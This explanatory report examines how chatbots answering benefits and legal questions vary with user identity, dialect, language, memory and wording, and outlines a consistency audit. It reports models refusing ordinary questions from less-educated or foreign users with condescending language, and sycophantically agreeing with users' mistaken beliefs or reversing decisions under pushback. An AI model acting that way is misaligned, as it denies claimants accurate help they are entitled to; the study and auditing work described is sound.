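$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\beta}}$$

Kearney and colleagues plot the coefficients without listing their values, and the benefits axis seems to be marked from 0 down to −0.05. At a coefficient of −0.05, a favorable answer with a probability of 50% for men has a probability of about 48.8% for women. If the probability for men is 90%, it is 89.5% for women.

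If the software draws the answer at random, the first of these shifts means that about one more woman in 80 is told she isn't eligible. At temperature 0, most small shifts have no effect. A drop from 90% to 89.5% still produces the favorable answer every time, but a drop from 50.5% to about 49% reverses the answer.

The paper also describes no correction for multiple testing. It counts a question as sensitive if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so about five of 100 questions would count even if the group made no difference. These false positives matter for non-binary users, for whom only 10–20% of questions were sensitive. They can't explain a figure above 50%, but with thousands of conversations even a trivial difference is detectable. There were few non-binary participants, so the lower share of sensitive questions for them may only reflect a lack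 of data.

The bias figures may also be more uncertain than the paper suggests. Kearney and colleagues dropped the statistical term for individual users from that analysis because it had very little variance and often prevented the calculation from working. Without it, the analysis treats repeated answers that follow one person's conversations as separate evidence.

The experiment also doesn't measure accuracy. Half the benefits questions come from people who don't qualify, so fewer "eligible" answers for women could mean more wrong refusals or fewer wrong approvals.

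### Later tests with the same questions

The closest replication is *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, by Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026). They added 50 of the benefits questions to the end of the PRISM conversations and of 26,521 conversations from a second dataset. They tested three open models, the newest being Qwen3.6 27B, recorded each model's answer rather than the probabilities, and corrected for multiple testing.

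After the correction, 25 of 48 comparisons for benefits still showed a significant difference between groups. In those 25, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged 2.52 percentage points and never exceeded 4.92. So the models' answers do differ between groups on average, but the net difference is typically about one question in 40, and at most about one in 20.

Individual conversations mattered far more. On the yes/no subjects, results after two different conversations could differ by up to 50 percentage points, or 25 questions out of 50. Most of this variation cancels out in a group average, so two claimants with the same facts can get very different advice even when the average gap is small.

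The topic of the earlier conversation was usually the best predictor of the answers. People who had talked about finding a job or writing emails were told more often that they should get benefits, and people who had talked about luxuries or immigration policy were told so less often. The benefits questions already contain the relevant facts, so the earlier topic shouldn't change the answers, even though a human adviser might also suspect that a job seeker is poor. There is no obvious reason why writing emails should make a difference.

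Topics can also create differences between groups without any guess about identity. Younger people in PRISM talked about job searches more often, and women talked more about recipes and travel. Including topics in the analysis reduced the influence of group membership by only about 14%, so something else also contributes to the gap.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of Kearney's result for non-binary people. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini, and used six types of cue to convey the user's group. Where gender made a difference on the benefits questions, the models told non-binary users more often that they could get benefits. The two studies could disagree because of the models or the cues. Weeber and colleagues also used only five conversations for each group, so an unusual topic in one of them could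 have affected the result. These conflicting findings don't justify assuming that models in general favor men on benefits questions.

They also found that models told older users more often that they were eligible, but only when the user's age was stated outright. Some of this difference may be correct, because age is a legal condition for benefits such as Medicare.

### Stated backgrounds

The simplest way to run this kind of test is to tell the model about the user. A team at MIT did so with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all now several generations old. The researchers put a short biography before questions about science and common misconceptions, varying the person's education, English proficiency and country of origin (MIT News, *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*).

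All three models were less accurate for people with less education and for non-native speakers, and the drop was largest for people who were both. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions from this combined group, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of refusals to less educated users and under 1% of refusals to highly educated ones. Claude also refused to answer questions about anatomy or nuclear power from less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered the same questions correctly for others.

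Because the question stayed the same, these results are strong evidence that the models' answers depended on the information they had about the person. But few people mention that they have little schooling when they ask about food stamps, and current models may behave differently. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) tested two models that gave career advice to users from eight identity groups. Neither model refused anyone, but their tone varied, including how much they hedged, which can be a material difference.

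*Consistency AI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) covers more models but is harder to interpret. It tested 19 models by asking each for five facts on each of 15 topics. Each request was repeated for 100 invented people whose age, sex, education, occupation and marital status reflected the US population. An embedding model measured how similar the replies were from person to person, with 1 as the highest possible score. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.91, and xAI's Grok-3 scored highest. Replies about the leaders of the G7 countries varied least, and those about the job market varied most.

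A score below 1 doesn't show that a model tailors facts to people. A person who asks twice for five facts about the job market may get a different five the second time, all of them true. The measure would also miss many errors that matter in benefits. "You have 90 days to appeal" and "You have 30 days to appeal" could score as very similar because their wording is nearly identical. But if the limit is really 90 days, the second answer would make some people give up too early. The ranking may still help in deciding which models to examine.

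### Names and dialects

Most people reveal something about themselves through how they write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues found that language models said fairly positive things about African Americans when the text named the race, but judged people who wrote in African American English negatively. The contrast was sharper in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in older models. Training had apparently taught the models to be careful about explicit mentions of race but not about dialect. According to Kearney and colleagues, the models also proposed harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in African American English.

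Dialect doesn't always lead to worse treatment. Haq and Saldías gave two small open models 2,219 sentence openings about race, gender, religion and politics to complete. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but less often when the instructions were in African American English or Singapore English rather than standard English. Answers to the dialect instructions were also slightly closer to the reference text from Wikipedia, but more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. The instruction in African American English began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", but the sentence to be completed stayed in standard English, so the test measures the reaction to a few striking words better than it measures how people from a community fare when they explain their own circumstances. Kearney and colleagues also cite a study that found no significant difference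 between the two dialects in recommendations of universities and places to live.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared demographic cues on the same questions in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. Their 14.8 million prompts asked for health, salary and legal advice in cases where the user's race and gender shouldn't matter. They signaled race through a first name, a stated identity, an earlier conversation or African American English, and tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models.

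The kind of cue affected the answers more than the user's group did. Changes in the answers for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the cue was the same, but changes for the same group correlated at only about 0.66 across different cues. Whether race seemed to help or hurt also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues had clearly opposite effects. If the direction shown by most cues is taken as correct, someone who tested a single cue would get the direction wrong about a third of the time.

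Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The table gives the share of Black-cued prompts for which each model guessed "Black".

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name, depending on the list of names | 5–11% | 9–36% | about 0% |
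| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo 2 never predicted that a user writing in the dialect was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. If the model did not infer the user's race, a stereotype about Black people can hardly explain this, and the wording must have affected the answers in some other way. Reading difficulty, for instance, predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and subject.

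The user's race, as inferred by GPT-5.2, had no detectable effect on the model's answers to yes/no questions about health and law. But GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,239 higher for users it inferred to be Black than for those it inferred to be white. Names had little effect in any of the models, and Weeber and colleagues found the same. Only one of their 24 comparisons showed a significant difference between groups when the operator's instructions included a name, compared with 20 of 24 when the user stated an identity. An audit that only swaps names, such as "Emily" for "Lakisha", could therefore pass a model that responds worse to users who write in dialect.

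The dialect results have a weakness too, because translating the questions may have changed the facts. GPT-5 nano did the translation, and a native speaker checked it. One translated question begins "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". In African American English, "done" usually marks something as completed, so a reader could think the weight loss is over, which might change the right advice. A benefits version of this test would need an expert to confirm that the translation kept the facts the same, and it would be better to have claimants who speak the dialect write the questions.

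### Spanish, Chinese and other languages

The language of a prompt can change which country's law a model applies. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Mandarin Chinese. None of the prompts named a country. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each answer relied on.

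All seven models were more likely to describe Chinese rules when the prompt was in Chinese and American rules when it was in English. About a quarter of GPT-5.4's English answers relied on US rules, but none of its Chinese answers did. Many answers stayed general or compared several countries. When the operator required a single answer, 74.5% of the English prompts produced US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese prompts produced Chinese rules.

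The models' guess is understandable, because most people who write in Chinese live in China. But it is wrong for a Chinese speaker in Ohio who has lost her job and wants to know about unemployment benefits. An assistant on Ohio's website can avoid the mistake if its instructions name the state. A general chatbot has to ask where she lives or at least say which country its answer is for. These prompts gave unusually little detail, so the error is probably rarer when people describe their situation.

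Wang and Suresh didn't test Spanish, the language American benefits agencies need most after English. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* describes an older test, from 2024, of five models on 25 election questions. Inaccurate information appeared in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones. With about 125 answers in each language, the gap is roughly 11 answers, and some of it could be due to chance.

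Newer models are more consistent across languages on some subjects. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of 172 medical exam questions correctly in both Spanish and English, and missed the same question in each. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on political questions in Switzerland's national languages. The language hardly affected the political position of answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude, but it changed the position of answers from Mistral's and Meta's models.

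The medical result is encouraging, but nearly perfect scores leave little room for a language gap to appear. A gap could be larger on benefits questions, where the best model on Vals AI's SNAP test scored only about 77%. Spanish policy documents may also be older or less complete than the English ones, which an exam can't show. A bilingual assistant that retrieves documents, like the SNAP prototype in a New Jersey State Policy Lab report (2026), would therefore have to be tested with those documents.

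### Memory as a source of identity cues

Chat products increasingly supply the cues about who is asking that researchers supplied in the experiments so far. ChatGPT's Memory feature, for example, keeps information about the user from one conversation to the next, and MIT News warns that such features could lead to worse treatment of already disadvantaged people. If Denise once asked for help with a cover letter, a note about it could accompany her SNAP question months later without appearing in the chat.

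The instructions that come with the memories also affect the answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a prompt containing the 20 stored memories most similar to the user's question. One version of the prompt allows the model to personalize the framing and examples of a factual answer, even when the core answer is the same for everyone. Under a more aggressive version, the model must always look for connections to the user's background. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized chatbots affect people over time, uses a prompt that limits the model to details clearly relevant to the question.

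The law determines what is relevant to a benefits question, though not always clearly. If the assistant has a memory that Denise started college, it should mention this rather than rely on it silently, because she may have left the course since. Two people who type the same message into an assistant with memory may be sending different prompts, and neither can see why the answers differ.

### Separating identity, dialect and context

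If a model refuses Carol more often than Denise, a tester can check whether identity is a cause by adding a note that the user is Black to Denise's message, without changing the wording. If refusals go up, the stated identity is affecting the model's answers. If they don't, the model might still be responding to an identity it infers from Carol's dialect, so the tester should also ask it to guess who wrote Carol's message and check whether refusals vary with its guesses. Tonneau and colleagues' experiment used this design, and it is the best of these studies for separating the effect of identity from that of wording.

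A model's stated guess is an imperfect guide to what it has picked up about the user, so Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the user's group from the numbers inside two of the models. The classifiers did better than chance, but their best scores were only about 40 out of 100 across all the groups and about 70 when there were two. The models seem to hold a weak signal of who the user is after a single ordinary conversation.

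None of these experiments directly checks whether the model understood the dialect. The tester can check by asking the model to list Carol's income, household size and hours before it answers. If the model lists the wrong income, it has misread her message. If the list is right, the tester can attach the same correct list to both Denise's and Carol's messages and ask again. Any remaining difference comes from how the messages are written.

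To test the effect of context, she needs earlier conversations on the same topic by people from different groups, and conversations on different topics by people from the same group. Neplenbroek and colleagues made this comparison with PRISM. In Gemma 3's salary advice, the average gap between recommendations was $1,494 for two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic. The gap was $14 larger when only the group differed ($1,508) and $184 larger when only the topic differed ($1,678). Kearney and colleagues' original design can't separate the effects of group and topic, because each conversation combines its author's identity, writing style and topic.

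One experiment can cover all the comparisons. Each base scenario would vary by stated identity (none, Black or white), language (standard English or dialect) and prior conversation (none, or one on either of two topics). The tester would send each of the 18 versions several times to measure how much the answers vary when nothing changes. She would also add positive controls, such as a wage above the limit.

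## Do answers change with the wording?

Denise can state her wage in one formal sentence, mention it in a story about a bad month, or ask "I make too much for stamps, right?" The legally relevant facts are the same each time. Some experiments find that such changes in wording have almost no effect on a model's answer, while others find that verdicts often depend on the form of the question. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in the legal tasks and in whether the experiments report the directional gap or the disagreement rate.

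### Bank complaints in 36 styles

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured both using complaints about financial firms that Americans had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The complaints come from ordinary people describing a money problem in their own words, though they are not benefits cases.

Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep all the facts. The styles covered every combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status. Priest explored 2,000 complaints, then registered hypotheses and tested them once on 1,000 new ones.

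Three systems chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy (such as correcting the customer's records) and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged its own rewrites, and the third, Jev, judged both sets. Jev gives a probability for each option instead of writing a reply, and Priest counted a high enough probability of money as an award.

Complaints written in the style of someone older, college-educated or of higher status did slightly better. But on the 1,000 new complaints, the largest gap in the rate of monetary awards in any system was 0.47 percentage points, between the college and high-school styles in GPT-4o-mini.

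Decisions on individual complaints were less stable. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money in 3.8% of pairs with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and 2.6–3.3% with Jev. Across all 36 styles, GPT-5-mini gave money to some versions but not others for 22.9% of complaints.

The pair figures look small partly because awards of money were rare. If a share $r$ of all answers are favorable and the disagreement rate is $D$, the chance that a favorable answer turns unfavorable in another variant is

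$$\frac{D}{2r}$$

GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6% of cases, so the chance that someone who got money would have missed out if they had written in another of the 36 styles is 3.8 / 17.2, or about 22%. For GPT-5-mini, which awarded money in 11.4% of cases, the chance is about 28%.

Priest had no answer key, so nobody knows which version got the right remedy. A model imitated how different groups write, so real complaints may differ more or less than these. According to the instructions, only about 3% of complaints usually lead to money, which may have affected how the systems treated doubtful cases.

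### What caused the variation

Each complaint had 432 scores from Jev, because there were 36 styles, two rewriting models and six possible orders for the three remedies. Priest used them to divide up the variation in the probability of money within each complaint:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Writing style, where it had the same effect in both models' rewrites | 1.6% |
| Which model did the rewriting | 47% |
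| The particular rewrite | 39% |
| Order of the options, and repeat noise | 12% |

The 39% is probably mostly due to chance differences in phrasing, but it could include effects of style that appeared with only one of the rewriting models, so the share for style could be higher than 1.6%. In a simpler comparison, too, rewriting a complaint at all mattered far more than whose style it imitated. On a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1, Jev's answers to two rewrites differed by an average of 0.091 when the rewrites were in the same style and 0.092 when they were in different styles.

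Some of the disagreement would have occurred without any rewriting. When Priest resubmitted identical texts to GPT-4o-mini on a later day, its answer changed to a different remedy for 2.8% of them, even at temperature 0. This figure counts changes between any of the three remedies, so it can't simply be subtracted from the 3.8% for money, but it suggests that a good part of the 3.8% is variation between repeated runs.

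The small group gaps in GPT-4o-mini went along mainly with vocabulary, grammar and politeness, and much less with the content of the complaint. The model apparently didn't need to recognize the group. When Priest had it label the writers, it called 96% of them young and 92% college-educated, yet its decisions still varied with the style. (Rewriting all complaints in one standard style narrowed these gaps but didn't make individual decisions detectably more stable.)

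### Whether the facts stayed the same

A system that ignores the complaint would also show small gaps, so Priest included positive controls. GPT-4o-mini edited 200 complaints, either adding a documented bank error with a dollar loss or making the problem the customer's own fault. The difference between responses to the two edits was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's ratio is so high because its style gaps were tiny, and it responded less than GPT-4o-mini to the added bank error.

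The facts therefore affect the answers of all three systems. But these ratios compare averages, and a system can respond strongly to facts on average while still giving different remedies for two versions of the same complaint. The edits also changed more than the facts, since complaints with a documented error seemed better argued.

The rewrites may also have changed facts by accident, in which case different remedies might be correct. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compared all 36 rewrites of each of 40 complaints with the originals. Claude flagged a material change in 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but both flagged the same rewrite in only 1.8% of cases. Both had caught nearly all the deliberate edits, so they seem to detect large changes reliably but not subtle ones.

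Priest removed every rewrite that either auditing model had flagged or that changed a dollar amount. GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on these complaints fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%, so altered facts explain little of its inconsistency, unless both auditing models missed many of them.

### Hardship stories and fixed thresholds

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, seem to have found the opposite of Priest's result. They tested whether emotional stories sway models that apply explicit rules, using nine scenarios about loans, emergency care and grade appeals. In one, a loan applicant has a credit score of 672 and needs 680. One version adds a vivid account of her housing problems, and another adds a passage of similar length on a topic such as a botanical garden. The model should refuse her in both. In the positive control, her score is 700, so the model should approve her.

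Eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave 14,618 answers to the emotional and neutral versions. The emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Chun and Elkins also report the effect as Cohen's $h$, which measures the difference between two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

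The effect size ($h$) here was 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in studies of how framing affects people. If about a third of applicants are approved, an $h$ of 0.003 is a difference of roughly 0.14 percentage points, and an $h$ of 0.3 is about 14 points. But the human figures come from other experiments, and nobody has given these nine scenarios to people.

This is a directional gap, and Priest's directional gaps were tiny too. Chun and Elkins also found that the decision differed between the emotional and neutral versions in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%). About 88 of these changes favored the applicant and 106 went against her, so they nearly canceled out. The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Chun and Elkins attribute the changes to random sampling, which is plausible because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7.

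The result also held without the instruction to ignore the story, without the rules that made such stories inadmissible, and with the story placed among the facts of the case. Even with the last two changes combined, the shift was 2.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero with that amount of data. Unusual thresholds, such as a credit score of 723, made no difference, so memorization of familiar cases alone doesn't explain the result.

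The positive controls show where the finding is weaker. Models almost always changed their answer when a number crossed a threshold. But in two grade appeals that depended on whether the student's documents were good enough, they answered correctly after the facts changed only 44% and 55% of the time. Since models often missed relevant changes in these appeals, an unchanged answer may not show that they can resist irrelevant ones. In another scenario, where the model had to decide whether a student had made "substantial progress", the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points. The interval runs from −1.5 to 17.9, so the true effect could be zero or large.

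In an extension to five immigration rules, answers shifted by a small but detectable 0.8 points in the applicant's favor. Stories of torture did not change answers about whether an asylum claim was filed in time, but the shift was 2.1 points for a rule about how long a citizenship applicant had been in the country. Chun and Elkins left out rules with many waivers because a sad story could be legally relevant to a waiver.

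In the paper's pilot with more persuasive stories, the average shift was only 0.6 points, but 43% of paired decisions differed. If a third of decisions are favorable, about 44% of randomly matched pairs would differ, so the calculation may have paired answers to different scenarios. This makes the 43% figure unsafe to rely on.

### Disputed words and split decisions

Verdicts change much more often when a case depends on interpretation. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes about the ordinary meaning of a word. In a similar real case, a contractor insured for "landscaping" had installed a trampoline in the ground, a child was hurt on it, and the question was whether the installation counted as landscaping.

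The researchers asked about each dispute in nine ways, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered", and whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about his cover. They converted every reply into a verdict of covered or not covered. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict for all nine wordings. GPT-4 was one of the most consistent models, but the published counts imply that it gave different verdicts for two wordings of the same question about 31% of the time.

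This probably overstates the problem for a current benefits assistant. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and GPT-4 is now old. Few claimants would ask a model whether it disagrees that they are not covered, and people find that wording confusing too. But even without the four forms that caused the most trouble, only a third of the combinations were unanimous.

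In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), ordinary rewording of questions about human-rights cases changed 14–23% of verdicts in five open models, although the facts and the legal authority stayed the same. The test had only 30 cases per model, so these percentages represent about four to seven verdicts per model.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) asked 20 model set-ups to decide 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides. The best advocate beat the worst between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on which model was judging. Each advocate argued for both sides equally often, so the merits of the cases can't explain the difference.

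A better argument may deserve to win, because it can contain a legal point that the other side missed. The order of the arguments should never matter, but reversing it changed the outcome in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14–17% for GPT-5.1 and 58% for the small GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting. A claimant whose lawyer writes her appeal could therefore gain from a better argument, and any claimant could gain or lose depending on where the argument appears in the prompt.

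### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | What changed | Pairs with different outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chun and Elkins | Explicit rules, mostly with clear answers | Emotional or neutral story | 2.9% |
| Priest | Remedies for bank complaints | Writing style | 2.6–6.3% |
| *Cited but Not Consulted* | Human-rights cases | Rewording | 14–23% |
| Purushothama and colleagues (GPT-4 only) | Meaning of insurance terms | Form of the question | 31% |
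| Suttle and Lillis | Appeals that divided judges | Order of arguments | 11–58% |

The first two rates are close, but favorable outcomes were much rarer in Priest's data. In Chun and Elkins' scenarios, where a third of the correct answers are favorable, a favorable decision had about a 4% chance of turning unfavorable in the matched version. That chance was 22% for GPT-4o-mini on the bank complaints.

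Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "income of at most $1,729", from standards, such as "good cause". *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) places them on a continuum according to how much discretion they give the decision-maker. A standard doesn't always make a model's answers inconsistent.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-5 act as a judge deciding which state's law applied to a car accident. Some versions used a fixed rule, while others used a standard, the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. GPT-5 chose the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, regardless of which party the story made more sympathetic. Human judges had done so 52% of the time. The original experiment was designed so that the standard also pointed to one answer, and the model received all the relevant legal materials. So an open phrase can still produce consistent answers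 if the materials make its meaning clear.

Models can be less consistent on hard cases. Posner and Saran cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of a set of legal disputes, even when the text was identical and the temperature was 0.

In a borderline case, the model's two possible answers are almost equally likely, so even the small shifts in probability that Kearney and colleagues measured can reverse the answer.

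How the facts are presented also matters. Chun and Elkins supplied the credit score in a labeled field, so the model only had to compare two numbers. Priest's systems had to work out what had happened, and whether the bank was at fault, from a free-form narrative, which gives the wording more chances to affect the result.

Some of the contrast also comes from how researchers count. Faghih and colleagues found that for up to 23% of questions, the original wording gave a different result from the usual one across paraphrases, while for up to 47%, at least two wordings in the set gave conflicting results. The second figure rises as testers add paraphrases. The changes again did not show up in accuracy in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of questions about contracts. One model changed nine of its 90 answers between two versions of the request but got exactly 68 right both times.

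The table can't prove that the task causes the difference, because the studies also used different models. A newer model might do better on the insurance questions than GPT-4 did, and among Suttle and Lillis's judges, the small models usually changed their decisions most. Testing one current model on all five tasks would make the comparison much stronger.

### An income limit, a household and good cause

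Chun and Elkins tested questions like whether $1,710 is under $1,729. A story about Denise's bad month should make little difference to the answer if the model has the current limit and her monthly wage.

Wording can still matter if the model has to calculate monthly income from a wage. Suppose a coworker of Denise's writes that she gets $14.30 an hour for 28 hours a week, which is $400.40 a week. SNAP rules allow states to convert weekly pay to monthly pay by multiplying it by 4.3. In a state that does so, her income is $1,721.72 and she passes the gross income test. A model that multiplies by 52 and divides by 12 gets $1,735.07, which is over the limit. If she had given the monthly figure the state uses, the model would not have had to convert anything.

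Who counts as a "household" depends partly on facts and partly on interpretation. If Carol and her boyfriend buy and cook all their food together, the answer is easy once the assistant has asked. If they share dinner on weekdays but each buys the rest of their own food, somebody has to decide whether they "usually" buy and prepare food together. The insurance disputes also required interpretation, and a small change in the question often changed the verdict.

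"Good cause" leaves the most room for judgment. SNAP can excuse some people who quit a job if they had good cause. One parent writes, "I resigned because I could not obtain childcare for the evening shift." Another writes, "they put me on nights n i had nobody for my kid so i left." Both parents give the same reason, but the model has to decide whether it is good enough, much as Priest's systems had to decide whether a bank's conduct deserved compensation.

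A tester can't copy Chun and Elkins' method for good-cause cases. They added a hardship story that was irrelevant by design, but in a good-cause case the hardship is often legally relevant. The tester has to keep the hardship the same and change only the wording. If one version adds that the parent first asked for day shifts, that may be a new relevant fact, in which case the two messages are no longer equivalent.

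An operator should therefore expect more disagreement between answers about good cause than between answers about the income limit, and shouldn't use a good result on one as evidence about the other. The size of the difference is unknown because none of these experiments used benefits rules.

### Leading questions and agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. If Denise writes "I make too much for stamps at $1,710, right?", a sycophantic model replies "Yes, unfortunately", and she doesn't apply. Wrongly agreeing with someone who expects to qualify does less harm, because the office will probably correct the mistake when that person applies.

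The form of the message affects how strongly models do this. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports 2026 experiments in which sycophancy was much higher when the user made a statement than when they asked a question, and higher still in the first person. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) describes a similar increase from questions to statements to firm convictions, but may be citing the same experiments. A question ending in "right?" falls between a question and a statement.

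*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites 2025 research that found a user's opinion could override a model's knowledge, whether or not the user claimed expertise. The effect was stronger when the opinion was in the first person than in the third. So "I don't think I qualify" should be riskier for Denise than "My friend says I don't qualify", and both should be riskier than "Does someone who earns $1,710 qualify?"

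In the insurance experiment, Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts shifted toward the answer it was asked to agree with. When Purushothama and colleagues asked whether it agreed that the policyholder was *not* covered, nearly all its verdicts were "not covered". The share of "covered" verdicts was 46 percentage points lower than when they asked whether it agreed that he was covered. Difficulty with the word "not" may explain part of this difference. Models don't always lean toward agreement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* cites work by Braun in which turning classification questions into questions about agreement made models say "no" more often.

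Tone can also have a large effect. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a model on topics that tend to invite sycophancy. The model agreed with the user 93% of the time when the prompt presented the exchange as a casual chat between friends, 5% of the time with a neutral prompt, and 2% of the time when the prompt presented the model as an expert. This is a reason to check whether an assistant agrees more with Carol than with Denise, especially if it has been instructed to be a friendly companion. It doesn't show that one would, because Carol's informal spelling is not the same as a prompt about friendship.

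Claimants also argue with answers they don't like. Suttle and Lillis first had models decide a case from the facts alone, then showed them an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11–18% of trials when the facts and the argument came in a new prompt, but in 55–66% when the conversation also included its first answer. GPT-5.1 changed its decision less often when it could see its first answer. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because the cases were hard and the arguments were serious. In a benefits chat, though, a claimant who objects to a correct answer could end up with a different answer than a claimant who accepts it, even if the objection contains no new facts.

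Denise's question has an answer that can be checked, so a model with the current limit should correct her mistake. If the model has only last year's limit of $1,696, it will probably not correct her, because that figure supports what she believes.

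## Running a consistency audit

No published experiment tested the agency's own assistant, so the agency needs an audit to find out how that assistant treats Denise and Carol. In a consistency audit, a tester sends the assistant many matched questions and counts how often the answers differ in ways that matter.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes the closest published procedure. An auditor picks a chatbot and a way to send it messages, collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects, submits every version and compares the quality of the replies. The method needs no access to the chatbot's code, so both the operator and an advocacy group can use it.

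Researchers audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, using example questions that Amazon had published. They used software to convert the questions into five dialects, and also made versions that lacked capitals, lacked punctuation or had added typos. They then entered 720 prompts by hand in the mobile app. Rufus gave more incorrect replies to prompts in African American, Indian and Singapore English than to those in standard English.

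Much of the trouble came from questions that left out a form of "to be". When a product question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time. When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus searched for other products instead of answering 69% of the time. Reading the failures, as well as counting them, can reveal faults specific enough for an operator to fix.

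A benefits audit can follow the same outline, but it also needs expert answers, positive controls and repeated questions.

### 1. Draw base scenarios from real questions

An agency can start with its own chat and phone logs, after removing names and case numbers. Outsiders have to use public sources. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* bases its scenarios on decisions SNAP clients often face and on problems they discuss in Reddit's food stamps forum. For appeals, California has a public registry of hearing decisions, which *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses as case data. These hearing decisions are in officials' language, so a tester should take the facts from them but look elsewhere for how claimants ask about such problems.

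A random sample of real questions would include many about card balances and office hours, on which answers probably differ less. The tester should therefore add scenarios near a legal boundary, such as an income $20 under the limit, a household that shares some of its meals, or a form that arrived a day late. She should also add scenarios about refusals and appeals, because a wrong answer there can make someone miss a deadline. Otherwise the sample may include very few of them. In Vals AI's SNAP benchmark, for example, only 14 of the 230 test questions concern denials or terminations.

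A policy expert then writes the correct answer for each scenario and records which state it applies to and when it expires. Income limits and maximum benefits change every October. In early 2025, an automatic test at Propel looked for "$292" as the maximum benefit for one person. That test would now mark the correct figure, $306, as wrong.

### 2. Write the variants

Each variant should change one thing, so the tester knows what caused any difference in the answers. A few can combine changes, such as dialect with typos, because real messages do.

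| Variant | What changes | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Word choice and sentence order | "Before tax" disappears |
| Spelling errors | Letters in ordinary words | A typo changes the dollar amount |
| Dialect | Grammar and vocabulary | "I been told them" loses the sense of "long ago" |
| Translation | Language | "Household" becomes "family" |
| Identity cue | A name, a stated background or an earlier chat | The stated age brings in a different rule |
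| Leading form | "I earn too much, right?" | The claimant's belief becomes a stated fact |

Dialect takes the most care, and the best method is to have speakers write the messages. The tester can give each writer the facts as notes ("lives alone; $1,710 a month before tax; wants food stamps") and ask how they would put the question to a friend who works at the office. Writers given a finished sentence in standard English tend to translate it word by word. People also adjust their language to whoever is asking. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, used only interviews in which an African American interviewer knew the speaker well, because people may shift toward standard English with a stranger.

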